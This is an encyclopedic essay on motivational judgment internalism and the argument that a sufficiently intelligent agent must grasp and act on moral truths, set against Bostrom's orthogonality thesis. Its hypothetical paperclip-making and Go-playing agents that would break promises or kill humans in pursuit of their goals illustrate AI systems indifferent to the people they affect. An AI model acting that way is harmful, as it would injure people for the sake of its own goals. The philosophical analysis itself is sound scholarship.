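# Motivational judgment internalism and whether a sufficiently intelligent agent must grasp moral truths

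## Why would anyone think that a very intelligent agent must be moral?

Motivational judgment internalism is a thesis in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what moral judgments are and whether anything makes them true. It holds that nobody can sincerely judge that she morally ought to do something without being motivated, at least a little, to do it. Suppose a man says that he ought to visit his sick father but has no motivation to go. An internalist will conclude that he does not really judge that he ought to go. Philosophers usually shorten the name to internalism and call the denial of the thesis externalism.

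The dispute mostly concerns human beings, but it bears on a wider question: could an agent be enormously intelligent and have no concern for morality at all? A common thought is that it could not. If there are truths about right and wrong, a sufficiently intelligent agent should be able to find them out, much as it would find out truths of mathematics. And if nobody can accept a moral truth without being moved by it, such an agent would come to care about acting rightly, whatever it cared about at the start. In steps, with φ (the Greek letter phi) standing for any action:

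1. There are moral truths, including truths about what a sufficiently intelligent agent itself ought to do.
2. Such an agent would come to judge some of those truths to be true.
3. Necessarily, whoever sincerely judges that she morally ought to φ is motivated, at least to some degree, to φ.
4. So a sufficiently intelligent agent is motivated, at least to some degree, to do some of what it ought to do.

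Premise 1 is a form of moral realism, premise 2 is the knowledge premise, and premise 3 is internalism. The conclusion depends on all three, so "the combined argument" is a fair name.

### The terms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) defines moral realism as roughly the view that moral judgments can be true or false and that some of them are literally true. This definition allows moral truths to depend on what a particular society approves of, in which case an intelligent outsider could learn them as a visitor learns table manners. People who make the combined argument usually mean a stronger realism, on which moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants.

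Cognitivism is the view that moral judgments are beliefs. A cognitivist need not be a realist, since they may hold that all these beliefs are false. Non-cognitivists think that moral judgments are attitudes closer to desire, such as approval or planning. They can easily explain internalism, because on their view a person who makes a moral judgment already has a motivating attitude. Cognitivists have more difficulty, because they have to explain how a belief could guarantee a motive.

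Some writers on artificial intelligence use "cognitivism" differently. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) uses it for the claim that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what the objectively true morality is, which is called the knowledge premise above.

Externalists agree that moral judgments usually move people, but deny that the judgments do this by themselves or by necessity. They think a moral judgment motivates when combined with some further state, such as a desire to do what is right, and that most humans happen to have such a state. The connection may even rest on deep features of human nature, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. An externalist can therefore expect almost every human to care about morality without expecting the same of an agent with a different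 nature.

Premise 3 needs the word "necessarily" because a regularity observed in humans, however well established, would not support any conclusion about an agent that is not human. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026), a survey of metaethical questions about artificial agents, describes the internalist's link between moral judgment and motivation as conceptual or metaphysical. The link is supposed to follow from what a moral judgment is.

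### Why the conclusion needs all three premises

The standard example is an agent whose only final goal, the only thing it pursues for its own sake, is to make paperclips. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), mentions this goal alongside two other deliberately pointless ones, counting the grains of sand on Boracay and calculating digits of pi forever. Having such a goal doesn't make the agent stupid. It may be a superb chemist, engineer and negotiator, and use all of these skills to make paperclips.

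Suppose that the three premises hold of this agent. There are things it ought to do, and it has correctly judged that it ought to do one of them, such as keeping a promise to a supplier when breaking it would yield more paperclips. By internalism, it has some motivation to keep the promise. Since its judgment is correct, it has some motivation to do some of what it ought to do, which is the conclusion. The argument is valid, meaning that if the premises are all true, the conclusion must be true.

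The argument is valid only on some readings of its premises. The truths the agent knows must include some about its own conduct, because an agent that knows only that doctors ought to be honest with their patients has not judged that it ought to do anything itself. "Judge" must also mean the same thing in the knowledge premise as in internalism, and much of the controversy over the argument is about what the word means. If an agent could judge in a thinner sense, by reliably sorting acts into right and wrong, its judgments might not motivate it.

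Realism alone does not show that a very intelligent agent must be moral, because it implies nothing about any agent's mind. Killing might be objectively wrong even if the paperclip agent has never considered the matter. If we add the knowledge premise, the agent knows the moral truth but may still not be motivated by it, just as a person can know every rule of a game without wanting to play.

Häggström illustrates the gap with a superintelligent program whose goal is to win games of Go, an example he takes from the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon. The program may well work out that killing all humans would violate the Ten Commandments more times than letting humans live. He suggests it would probably react with "Yes, but so what". He finds it more plausible that the program would hold back if the Ten Commandments were the objectively true morality, but he insists that their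 truth would not be enough without something to connect knowing it with caring about it.

Informal versions of the argument often leave this connection out. Stuart Armstrong's *General purpose intelligence* defends the view that intelligence does not fix an agent's goals, and argues against the instinctive idea that a smart enough AI would figure out the right morality and all would be well. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* comes closer to a complete argument. It imagines a mind millions of times smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann. Such a mind would realise that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and if it were really rational, it would begin to pursue pleasure. This assumption about rationality replaces the internalism of the combined argument, and it needs its own defence. Even so, the essay claims only to reduce its author's confidence in the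 opposing view to about 50 per cent.

*Against Coercion* (2026) makes a similar assumption. It proposes that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, there is a decent chance that humans and AI will agree about moral values. It adds that an AI that is a genuine moral agent will align with the objective values whether or not its designers want it to. If "genuine moral agent" covers only agents that act on the moral truths they know, the paper has assumed the link between moral knowledge and motive.

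Internalism alone does not show that an intelligent agent would be moral, because it ties motivation to moral judgments whether or not they are true. If internalism is right, someone who sincerely but wrongly judges that she ought to denounce her neighbour to the secret police will have some motivation to denounce him. An intelligent agent with false moral views would likewise be motivated to act on them. The argument needs both realism and the knowledge premise to ensure that at least some of the agent's moral motives favour acting rightly.

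### The conflict with the orthogonality thesis

The combined argument matters to people who think about artificial agents chiefly because it conflicts with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could, in principle, go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out the means to an end. For example, the thesis allows for an extremely intelligent agent whose final goal is to make paperclips.

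Because the thesis concerns what is possible, the three premises contradict it only if they cover every possible agent above some level of intelligence. Internalism already does, because it includes the word "necessarily". The knowledge premise must likewise be that any agent so intelligent would grasp some moral truths. If it is only that most would, an exception remains possible, and the paperclip example requires only one possible exception. The philosopher Leonard Dung makes this point in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* about a related proposal, that moral learning and other learning depend on each other. He observes that even if this dependence made a superintelligence very likely to be moral, the orthogonality thesis as stated would survive, though arguably its spirit would not.

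On the strict reading, the premises rule out a sufficiently intelligent pure paperclip maker. If it is intelligent enough, it makes a true moral judgment about what it ought to do. Suppose it again judges that it ought to keep the promise, even though doing so means having fewer paperclips. It then has some motivation to keep the promise, and this motivation cannot come from its desire for paperclips. So it wants something other than paperclips and what leads to them, which contradicts the hypothesis that paperclips were its only final goal. The same argument applies to any goal that conflicts with a moral truth the agent would have to know. *The Domain of Orthogonality* states the result in terms of Bostrom's graph, a large part of which would be empty if there were moral truths that motivate whoever grasps them.

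On these readings, realism, the knowledge premise, internalism and the orthogonality thesis cannot all be true. A defender of orthogonality can reject realism and deny that there are moral truths. She can reject the knowledge premise and hold that an agent might be brilliant at planning and prediction but still miss moral truths, perhaps because it lacks some separate faculty. Or she can reject internalism and hold that the paperclip maker knows what it ought to do but does not care. Someone who rejects all three options must give up the orthogonality thesis, at least for the highest levels of intelligence.

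Bostrom anticipated this objection. He notes that the Humean theory of motivation, on which belief never motivates without a desire, would block it. He adds that his orthogonality thesis does not depend on that theory, because it would also hold if an agent could have standing desires strong enough to override whatever motives its beliefs produce. Such an agent would have a little moral motivation but still make paperclips, so its behavior would hardly change. It would be a counterexample to orthogonality only for a reader who insists that paperclips be its sole final goal.

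### How little the conclusion says

Bostrom's reply works because the combined argument has a weak conclusion. "Some of what it ought to do" might be a small part of morality. An agent could see that it ought to keep promises and have no view, or a mistaken one, about killing. "To some degree" might mean very slightly, so the conclusion also fits an agent that would give up one paperclip, but not two, to save a human life.

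Internalists generally do not defend a stronger thesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that contemporary authors reject, apparently without exception, the idea that moral motivation ordinarily overrides every other motive. Ordinary experience supports them, since people who sincerely think they ought to give more to charity spend the money on holidays. Many internalists weaken their thesis further, claiming that moral judgment guarantees motivation only in agents who are rational or psychologically normal.

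Writers on artificial intelligence have often drawn a stronger conclusion. Häggström formulates internalism as the claim that any sufficiently intelligent agent who knows the true morality is compelled to act in accordance with it. He calls the combination of realism, learnable moral truth and this kind of internalism the Moral Realism Tall Order. He says that if it held, one could expect the paperclip maker to abandon its goal for something more in line with objective morality. *How many philosophers accept the orthogonality thesis?* likewise argues that anyone who accepts both realism and internalism should think that every sufficiently intelligent agent would end up with the same motivations.

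Neither result follows from internalism as most philosophers define it. To get from some motivation to right action, one must also assume that the agent knows the moral truths that matter most in its situation, and that its moral motives are stronger than its others. These assumptions are substantial, and a person can reject both while accepting all three premises of the combined argument. Anyone who hopes that intelligence will make AI safe must also assume that the moral truths would favour human beings, which *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) rightly lists as a separate premise.

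### Internalism about judgments, moral facts and reasons

Philosophers use "internalism" for several theses, and the combined argument can seem stronger than it is if the word's meaning shifts partway through. The theses are easier to tell apart in a single example, in which Anna has found a wallet full of cash with the owner's address inside.

Judgment internalism says that if Anna sincerely judges that she ought to return the wallet, then she has some motivation to return it, whether or not her judgment is correct. This is the thesis in premise 3. The longer name "motivational judgment internalism" distinguishes it from a variant on which Anna's judgment guarantees that she has a reason to return the wallet. The variant would not work in the combined argument, whose conclusion is about what the agent is motivated to do, because an agent may have a reason to do something without being at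 all motivated to do it.

Existence internalism is about moral facts. According to this view, returning the wallet could be good only if grasping its goodness were capable of motivating people. The view places no condition on Anna's opinions. If she mistakenly thought it good to burn the wallet, existence internalism would not imply that she had any motive to burn it. A version of the combined argument could use this thesis, but "capable of motivating" would have to become "certain to motivate any agent that grasps it". Otherwise the paperclip maker might grasp the fact without being motivated by it.

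Reasons internalism, associated above all with Bernard Williams, is about reasons for action. On this view, Anna has a reason to return the wallet only if she could be motivated to return it, which Williams thinks depends on what she already cares about. She may have a reason if she cares about honesty, the owner, or her reputation, but she has none if nothing she cares about would lead her to return it. Tresan, who sorts internalist claims by their subject, describes judgment internalism as the claim that moral beliefs entail attitudes, meaning any feelings or motives, and reasons internalism as the claim that reasons entail them.

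Reasons internalism does not support the combined argument and may undermine it. Suppose that none of the paperclip maker's existing motives could lead it to spare human lives. Reasons internalism then implies that it has no reason to spare them. If, as many philosophers believe, an agent who morally ought to do something must have a reason to do it, then it is not true that the paperclip maker morally ought to spare human lives. Premise 1 then fails for that agent, at least where human lives are concerned, because there is no such truth about its conduct for it to discover. A realist of the stronger kind will want to resist this conclusion, either by rejecting Williams's view of reasons or by denying that moral obligations always supply reasons.

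### From Socrates to artificial agents

The idea that knowing the good is enough to make someone pursue it goes back at least to Plato. In the *Protagoras*, Socrates argues that nobody willingly takes a worse course when he knows that a better one is open to him. He considers what people call giving in to temptation a kind of ignorance, and later philosophers sum up his position as "virtue is knowledge". This argument is about what is good for the agent himself, but it extends to morality because Socrates also believes that being virtuous is good for the virtuous person.

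Plato's *Republic* applies the idea to politics. J. L. Mackie, a twentieth-century philosopher who denied that objective values exist, described Plato's view in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The rulers of Plato's ideal city are philosophers whose education has taught them to know the Forms, eternal realities such as the Good and Justice. Plato thinks these philosopher-kings can safely hold unchecked power because their knowledge alone will drive them to pursue what is good and will overrule any contrary inclination.

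On Mackie's reading, Plato held a far stronger thesis than modern internalists do. Plato's rulers know the good itself, and the motive that comes with this knowledge always overrides any other. With premises like these, the combined argument would show that a sufficiently wise agent acts well. Most optimism about intelligent machines depends on something close to Plato's version, which almost nobody now defends.

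The argument entered discussions of artificial agents as an objection to Bostrom. His 2012 paper already mentions the possibility that enough intelligence might lead an agent to certain beliefs, which would necessarily produce certain motivations. By 2013, participants in online debates about the paper had separated the argument's premises. One pointed out that realism alone implies nothing about how intelligence relates to goals, but that it conflicts with the orthogonality thesis when combined with internalism and the assumption that an intelligent agent would grasp some moral truths. John Danaher's *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) called this the "motivating belief objection" and described it as a major philosophical objection to the thesis.

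Academic papers on this question usually cite Häggström's *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019). The framework combines the orthogonality thesis with the claim that agents with very different final goals will seek many of the same means, such as resources and their own survival. Häggström probes it from four directions, including moral realism, and judges the resulting criticisms far from conclusive. He argues, there and again in 2021, that the existence of a true morality would not be enough to make intelligent agents moral, because they would also have to be able to learn it and be bound to act on it. The Go-playing program illustrates this point. Dung credits Häggström with the argument that these conditions together entail a moral superintelligence, though Häggström doubts that they all hold.

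Dung also uses the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers to gauge how many specialists accept the premises. Of the metaethicists surveyed, about 65 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism and about 41 per cent towards internalism, against 45 per cent for externalism. If the same people answered both questions, the share holding both realism and internalism could be anywhere from roughly 7 to 41 per cent. It would be about 27 per cent if the two opinions were unrelated, but it is probably lower, since Dung thinks it clear that being a realist makes a philosopher more likely to be an externalist.

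## Why think that moral judgments necessarily motivate?

Much of the case for internalism begins from what we ordinarily expect of each other. Michael Smith, whose book *The Moral Problem* (1994) shaped most of the later debate, asks us to imagine that a charity is collecting for famine relief and he is unsure whether to give. A friend convinces him that he should, and then a collector knocks at the door. The friend will now expect him to give. If he doesn't, she will look for a special explanation, such as a change of mind or weakness of will.

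Faraci and McPherson (2016), in *Ethical Judgment and Motivation*, contrast this case with two that would puzzle nobody, in which Smith keeps his money after coming to believe only that a donation would help World Vision, or only that etiquette calls for one. They connect the example with an idea from R. M. Hare, a mid-twentieth-century Oxford philosopher, that when a man's conduct does not match what he says about how one ought to act, we tend to treat his conduct as the better guide to what he really thinks. This would make little sense unless we took such judgments and motives to go together.

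These expectations are limited evidence, as Faraci and McPherson say. They show most directly what we tacitly believe about such judgments, and our beliefs could be wrong. They also don't establish that the link is necessary. Someone who switches on a kettle expects it to boil and suspects a fault when it doesn't, but she doesn't think that kettles necessarily boil.

The word "should" is also ambiguous. Smith may have concluded that he should give, all things considered, or only that he morally should. Faraci and McPherson write about judgments that purport to settle what to do, and they treat it as controversial whether moral judgments have the same authority. If a woman thinks that she morally should donate, but that on balance she should spend the money on her children, it is no surprise when she doesn't donate. She may feel some motivation to give, but the example gives us less reason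 to insist that she must.

### Smith's argument from changes of mind

Smith's best-known argument starts from the narrower observation that when a good and strong-willed person changes her moral judgment, her motivation reliably changes to match. ("Strong-willed" here means free of weakness of will, depression and the like.) David Copp doubts that moral motivation is this reliable, but most externalists accept the observation and try to explain it.

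Lillehammer (1997), in *Smith on Moral Fetishism*, sets out the argument with the case of a voter. Suppose Ruth has always voted for the libertarian party and thinks it right to do so. A friend then convinces her that it is right to vote for the social democrats instead. If Ruth is a good and strong-willed person, we expect her to want to vote for the social democrats at the next election and to lose her wish to vote libertarian. Smith asks what explains this change.

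Internalists can answer that Ruth's old judgment brought one motive with it and her new judgment brings another. Externalists can't say this, because they think a moral judgment does not guarantee any motive. They must say that something else in Ruth, presumably a desire, combines with her new judgment to make her want to vote differently. The obvious candidate is a desire to do what is right, but that phrase is ambiguous.

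James Dreier illustrates the ambiguity with the sentence "Kalista desires to do what is right", which Carbonell (2013) borrows in *De Dicto Desires and Morality as Fetish*. It could mean that for each thing that is in fact right, such as feeding her children or keeping a promise, Kalista wants to do that thing, whether or not she thinks of it as right. Philosophers call this a desire *de re*, meaning that it is about the thing itself. The sentence could also mean that Kalista has a general desire to do whatever is right. This is a desire *de dicto*, about whatever fits the description, and she could have it without any idea what the right thing is.

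Smith thinks neither kind of desire helps the externalist. Before the conversation, Ruth's *de re* desire to do what she thought right was just a desire to vote libertarian. That desire does not explain why she now wants to vote for someone else. If moral judgments do not necessarily motivate, she could just as well keep wanting to vote libertarian while thinking it wrong.

A *de dicto* desire does explain the shift. Ruth wanted all along to vote in whatever way was right, and she has changed her mind about which way that is. Lillehammer points out that the desire has to cover every right action. If Ruth wanted only to perform some right action or other, she could satisfy that desire by feeding a neighbour's cat, and it would not affect her vote.

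Smith objects that good people care directly about honesty, justice, and their children and friends. He thinks that someone whose one basic moral concern is to do whatever is right, and who cares about these things only because it is right to do so, has "a fetish or moral vice".

Smith supports the charge of fetishism with an example from Bernard Williams, in which a man can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. Williams said that a husband who needs to reflect that morality permits saving one's wife in such situations has "one thought too many". Smith's imagined externalist has an even worse motive, because he wants to save his wife only as a way of doing the right thing. Good people's motives do follow their moral judgments, and Smith claims that externalists can explain this only by treating good people as fetishists. He concludes that externalism is false.

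### Other explanations of the shift

Smith's argument fails if externalists can explain the shift in motivation without a general desire to do what is right, and in many cases they can. Strandberg (2007), in *Externalism and the Content of Moral Motivation*, describes a woman who thinks it right not to give money to the beggars in her town because she believes they will spend it on drugs. She then learns that they won't. Her judgment and her motivation change together because both depend on her belief about whether giving money to the beggars helps them. She has wanted to help people in need all along, and this desire is a direct concern for them that doesn't involve the thought of rightness.

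Ruth's case is harder to explain if her friend's basic values have changed, and not just her friend's beliefs about what the parties will do. Strandberg imagines a version of the beggar case in which this happens. The woman used to think that actions are right because they help people to look after themselves, and she comes to think that they are right because they meet people's needs. An externalist can still explain her new motivation if she already had some desire to meet people's needs, which her old moral view gave her no occasion to act on. People plausibly often have such a desire. Someone who gives up egoism for a more altruistic view, for example, usually had some unselfish dispositions before. Strandberg concedes that this will not be true in every case.

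For the remaining cases, externalists can say that a moral belief sometimes causes a new desire directly. Copp suggests that a good person may be disposed to want, immediately, whatever she comes to believe is right. Once she concludes that giving to the beggars is right, she wants to give to them, and this desire is for giving to them rather than for doing what is right. Lillehammer agrees that moral beliefs sometimes cause desires in this way, and adds that when they don't, the person need not be irrational.

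Kauppinen (2013), in *Intuition and Belief in Moral Motivation*, argues that a feeling can cause both a moral belief and a motive. Consider a man who reads survivors' accounts of the bombing of Hiroshima and is horrified. His horror may both convince him that the bombing was wrong and move him to campaign against nuclear weapons. His motivation closely matches his judgment even though the judgment did not produce it. Kauppinen takes a middle position. He thinks that moral intuitions consist of emotions and motivate by their nature, but that moral beliefs need not motivate.

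Smith could ask why any of these mechanisms should be so reliable in good people. Lillehammer replies that we call people good and strong-willed only if their motives reliably follow their moral judgments, so it is no surprise that such people meet this condition. How a particular person comes to meet it is a question for psychology. He also points out that under Smith's own principle, people whose motives don't follow their judgments are practically irrational, but the principle doesn't explain how everyone else's motives come to follow theirs.

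### Is it a fetish to want to do what is right?

Other replies accept that good people want to do whatever is right and deny that this is a fault. Copp observes that a good person can have this desire alongside direct ones, such as a desire for the good of the people she loves. Smith's example is repellent because the person in it has only one basic moral desire, but externalists say only that some desire has to connect judgment and motive.

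Carbonell notices that the drowning case does not fit Smith's purpose for a similar reason. Williams's husband has two thoughts, that the woman is his wife and that morality permits him to save her. He may love her enough to jump in without the second thought, and have it only because he is scrupulous. Even his wife would sometimes want him to have it. If he could reach her only by driving his boat through twenty swimming children, he ought to ask first whether saving her was permissible.

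Sigrún Svavarsdóttir gave perhaps the fullest defence of the desire to be moral in a 1999 paper. Wallace (2001), reviewing it, says she "basically bites the bullet" by accepting that this desire is exactly what moves good people. On her account, when a good person judges that she ought to comfort a grieving colleague, her desire to be moral leads her from that judgment to wanting to comfort him. She can still respond directly to his distress, without thinking about morality. The new desire may also outlast its origin, so that she later wants to comfort him for his own sake and would do so even if the question of duty never came up.

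Svavarsdóttir also says that a real moral fetishist would hold everyone to rigid standards, refuse to reflect on the basis for those standards, and treat the question "Why be moral?" as irreverent. Wanting to do what is right does not make anyone behave like this.

Dreier's own solution uses a second-order desire, a desire about one's desires. On this model, a good person wants to care directly about whatever is right. After Ruth changes her mind, she wants to care about the things that she now thinks make the social democrats the right choice, such as better schools for poor children. If she succeeds, she cares about the schools for their own sake, not just as a means to being moral.

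*Motivational Internalism and the Second-Order Desire Explanation* (2021) objects that this amounts to internalism. It argues that the second-order desire makes a person's desires more unified and coherent, so rationality requires it. Every rational agent would then have some motivation to act on her moral judgments. The objection succeeds only if a rational agent must want to care about what is right, and an externalist will deny that. Someone with no moral concerns and no wish to acquire any may have perfectly coherent desires.

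In some cases the desire to do what is right even seems admirable. Lillehammer describes a woman at a party who is temporarily tired of her husband. A charming stranger tempts her to have an affair. She judges that it would be wrong because it would hurt her husband, but for the moment she is indifferent to his feelings. She goes home because she wants to do the right thing. It would be better if she cared about him, but since she doesn't, her desire to do what is right is to her credit.

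In his other example, a father discovers that his son is a murderer and judges that it is right to tell the police, knowing that the boy will be executed. It would be bizarre to demand that a good father have a direct desire to send his son to his death. If he goes to the police at all, we would rather he went reluctantly and out of conscience.

Carbonell adds cases in which people's feelings lag behind their judgments. She imagines someone who has often driven while tired, decides that this is wrong, and still feels like doing it. Until his feelings catch up, his general desire to do what is right can keep him off the road. Carbonell thinks we should expect a lag, and even approve of it, when someone's old commitments are deep. If a painter concludes that he must give up his art for a more demanding moral life and immediately feels no regret, he was perhaps never very committed to painting.

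The desire is also useful to people who do not yet know what is right. Carbonell gives the example of a voter deciding whether to support a higher minimum wage, who has learned that economists who care about the poor disagree about it. She has no direct desire to vote either way, but she wants to vote rightly, so she reads and thinks about the question. Once she decides, the same desire moves her to vote accordingly. A person with only direct concerns would have less reason to treat the question as one about what she ought to do.

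Lillehammer finally turns the charge of fetishism against Smith, arguing that being motivated by one's moral judgments no matter what they were would be a fetish too. Smith's principle is that anyone who judges an action right is motivated to do it unless she is practically irrational. Suppose that someone comes to think that morality requires drowning disabled babies at birth, but feels no inclination to do it. Smith's principle implies that he is irrational, but most people would be relieved that his judgment had not motivated him.

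These replies seriously weaken the argument. Externalists can explain most changes of motivation without the desire to do whatever is right, and where they need that desire, it seems respectable. Philosophers still discuss the charge. Bosco (2025) raises a new challenge to it in *Is De Dicto motivation manifestly a no-go?*. Lerm (2024), in *What is moral fetishism?*, considers its role in the debate over whether an action deserves moral praise when someone does it because it is right or when she does it for the reasons that make it right. Smith has revised some of his views since 1994 but thinks that much of his book's argument survives. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) still thinks a central task of metaethics is to make sense of "some sort of necessary connection" between moral judgments and motivation.

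### Hare's missionary

An older argument is about the meaning of moral words. In *The Language of Morals* (1952), Hare imagines a missionary who lands on an island of cannibals with a grammar book that translates one of their words as "good". The missionary uses "good" for people who are meek and gentle, but he finds that the islanders use their word for people who are bold and burly and collect more scalps than average.

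Hare thinks the grammar book is right to translate the islanders' word as "good" rather than as something like "fierce". The islanders use the word to commend people, as English speakers use "good", and this makes the translation correct even though the two peoples commend such different things.

The translation matters because it determines whether the missionary and the islanders disagree. They plainly do disagree, about what sort of person to admire and to be. But if "good" simply meant "meek and gentle" and the islanders' word meant "bold and burly", the missionary could accept what an islander said in calling a great scalp-collector good. Hare infers that the core of the word's meaning is its use in commending. Since people commend things in order to guide choices, internalism seems to follow with little further argument.

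Externalist realists may explain the disagreement in another way. Two peoples can disagree about which plants are medicinal because both are talking about the power to cure, and at least one of them has false beliefs about which plants have it. Similarly, the missionary and the islanders may both be talking about the same property, goodness, and the islanders may be badly mistaken about who has it. But externalists must then explain why the islanders' word refers to goodness when they apply it almost entirely to the wrong people. The most obvious answer is Hare's point that the word guides admiration and choice on the island as "good" does elsewhere.

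Externalists do better to accept the point and ask how much follows from it. The missionary translates the word by watching what the islanders in general do with it: whom they honour, what they teach their sons, and what they reproach each other for. Suppose he then meets an islander who uses the word fluently and agrees with his neighbours about who is good, but does not care at all about being good himself. The missionary has no reason to translate the word differently for this man. The man means the same by it as the other islanders do, because he learned it from them and uses it to talk to them.

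The word "dangerous" works similarly. We use it mainly to warn, and if a word had no connection with caution in a language, it would not mean "dangerous" in that language. Yet a reckless skater can believe that the ice is dangerous and have no inclination to keep off it. A community's use of a word can fix its meaning without fixing the motives of each person who uses it sincerely.

Hare held that people sometimes use moral words in an "inverted commas" sense, to report what others call good, and he could say that the indifferent islander is only doing this. That may be true of some indifferent speakers, but the translation case gives no reason to think it is true of all of them, because the missionary relies on facts about the islanders as a group.

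Some internalists have therefore moved the necessary connection between moral judgment and motivation from the individual to the community. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tresan considers a proposal on which a person's belief counts as moral only if beliefs with that content motivate people in her community. This proposal fits the missionary case well, but it allows an individual member of the community to make moral judgments without being motivated to act on them.

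### What moral judgments are for

Internalists also appeal to the purpose of moral judgment. Kauppinen reports that they think morality is distinctively practical, and that the practice of making moral judgments would otherwise seem pointless. If a people sorted actions into right and wrong as carefully as birdwatchers sort birds, but their verdicts never affected what they did, how they raised their children, or whom they blamed, it would be hard to see why they took the trouble. It would also be hard to believe that they were making moral judgments. Internalists argue that if bearing on action is part of what makes a judgment moral, a judgment that did not motivate would not be a moral judgment.

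This argument doesn't establish internalism, because the imagined people never act on any of their verdicts, whereas internalism is a claim about each person and each judgment. Moral judgment may be impossible where everyone is always indifferent to morality, yet possible for someone who is sometimes indifferent to it. Similarly, a banknote is still money when a particular shopkeeper refuses it, even though money would have no point if nobody ever accepted it.

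A thing can have a function and fail to perform it. The function of a smoke alarm is to warn people of fire, and a device must have been made or used for this purpose to be a smoke alarm, but it is still a smoke alarm when its battery is flat. So even if the function of moral judgment is to guide action, it does not follow that every moral judgment guides action.

Moral judgment would still serve its purposes if its link to motivation were reliable but contingent. People use moral judgments to decide what to do together, to bring up children, and to predict how others will behave. These uses only require that moral judgments usually motivate the people who make them, and externalists can offer explanations of why they usually do. David Brink suggests that if sympathy is a deep and widespread part of human psychology, as David Hume thought, then moral motivation can be widespread and predictable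 without being necessary. Peter Railton's explanation is that people generally care about being able to justify their conduct from a more impartial standpoint.

The practice depends more on how strong moral motivation is than on whether it is necessary. Suppose that every moral judgment necessarily came with a motive too faint ever to affect anyone's behaviour. Internalism would be true, since it doesn't require the motive to have any particular strength, but moral judgment would be as idle as it is among the people who only sort actions. Now suppose that moral judgments strongly motivated almost everyone but did not motivate a few people at all. Moral life would go on much as it does now, even though internalism would be false. So internalism does not guarantee the strong motivation that gives moral judgment its point, and externalism allows for it.

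Wallace thinks that externalists still leave something out. On Svavarsdóttir's account, some people happen to want to be moral and others don't, and he objects that this makes moral motivation optional, "rather like a taste for clams or the color azure". On his view, a good person sees the rightness of an action as a reason to do it, and her motive as a fitting response to that reason. If the motive were not fitting, morality might turn out to be a collective fetish after all, because people would be devoted to something that did not merit their interest.

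The complaint is fair, but it does not support internalism about judgments, which Wallace himself rejects. He allows that a man might sincerely accept that he is obliged to help persecuted strangers and be too depressed to care, or might accept the obligation without taking it to give him any reason to act. Wallace instead defends a connection between moral requirements and the motives of people who deliberate correctly and are rational. He derives this connection from the claim that moral considerations are reasons for everyone. He admits that this claim is substantive and that nobody can establish it by examining the concept of morality alone.

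### A necessary link or a regular one?

The examples of the famine appeal and the voter support a regular link between a person's moral judgments and her motives. The voter example can't easily support more than that, because Smith's observation covers only good and strong-willed people, and an explanation of why their motives follow their judgments need not apply to anyone else. Smith's considered thesis is conditional for a related reason. *Smith on the Practicality and Objectivity of Moral Judgments* (Strandberg 2024) quotes his thesis that someone who judges an action right is either motivated to do it or practically irrational, as people may be when they suffer from apathy or addiction. Smith thinks that the argument from changes of mind also supports the unconditional thesis, but the argument doesn't rule out a bad person who knows what is right and is indifferent to it.

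Hare's missionary example and the argument from function support a necessary link between a community's moral practice and the motives its members generally have. The link can therefore hold even if some individuals are not moved by their own moral judgments.

The combined argument requires that any agent's moral judgments must motivate it, and showing this takes a theory of what a moral judgment is. If judging an act wrong consists in having a negative feeling towards it, then nobody could make the judgment without the feeling. Faraci and McPherson cite Jesse Prinz as a philosopher who takes this approach. He argues from psychological evidence that moral judgments consist of emotional attitudes, and a claim about what something consists of applies to every possible case, unlike a record of what usually accompanies it. Non-cognitivists also have such a theory, but many of them defend it because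 it explains internalism well, so they cannot then use it as independent evidence for internalism.

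## Can someone judge an act wrong and not care at all?

The best-known objection to internalism concerns the amoralist, a person who makes moral judgments but is not motivated by them at all. David Brink gave the objection its standard form in the 1980s. We seem able to conceive of an amoralist, since we can describe one without contradicting ourselves, and this suggests that an amoralist is possible. But if internalism is true, anyone who judges that she ought to do something must have some motivation to do it, so an amoralist is impossible. Brink concludes that internalism is false.

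Internalism is a claim about what is necessary, so, as Faraci and McPherson note, a single possible amoralist would refute it. The objection therefore works even if no amoralist has ever lived. A non-human amoralist would also refute internalism, such as a paperclip maker that judged that it ought to keep its promise but did not care.

Brink adds that philosophers have long taken seriously the amoralist, a sceptic who accepts that morality requires something of him but asks why he should care. If internalism is true, nobody could be in that position, and Brink thinks internalists are dismissing a challenge they ought to answer. This point is weaker than the main objection, because people who are not completely indifferent can also ask "Why be moral?" For example, a man who feels a slight pull towards paying his taxes can still ask why he should act on it.

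### Patrick

It is hard to tell from a one-line description whether an amoralist is possible. Svavarsdóttir's 1999 paper gives a fuller description, which Bromwich quotes at length in *Motivational Internalism and the Challenge of Amoralism*. A woman named Virginia has helped a stranger who faces political persecution. She did it because she thought it was right, although it endangered her social standing. She then meets Patrick, who could help a similar stranger at no apparent risk but has done nothing.

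Virginia appeals first to his compassion. Patrick replies, rather wearily, that he has no inclination to concern himself with the plight of strangers. She tells him that he has a moral obligation to help and the injustice is enormous. He readily agrees, but still cannot be bothered to help. She points out that helping would be almost no burden to him, and he answers that the burden is not really the issue. Afterwards he shows no regret for what he said or for not helping.

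Patrick differs from several people whom internalists can easily accept, such as the weak-willed person. Bromwich mentions two co-workers who eagerly start an affair while believing that it is wrong to cheat on their partners. They may well feel some reluctance, which their desire for each other overcomes, and internalism requires no more than that. Patrick has no such competing desire. An internalist could say that he has a very faint motive to help and that his laziness is stronger, but nothing he says or does shows this motive.

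Another case is the liar. Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues, in *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism*, observe that we are likely to doubt the sincerity of someone who says that eating meat is wrong but shows no motivation to avoid it. Sometimes we would be right to doubt it. For example, a criminal who remorsefully tells the court that he did wrong may only want a shorter sentence. But Patrick gains nothing by agreeing with Virginia. If he had wanted to get rid of her, he could have said that he owed strangers nothing.

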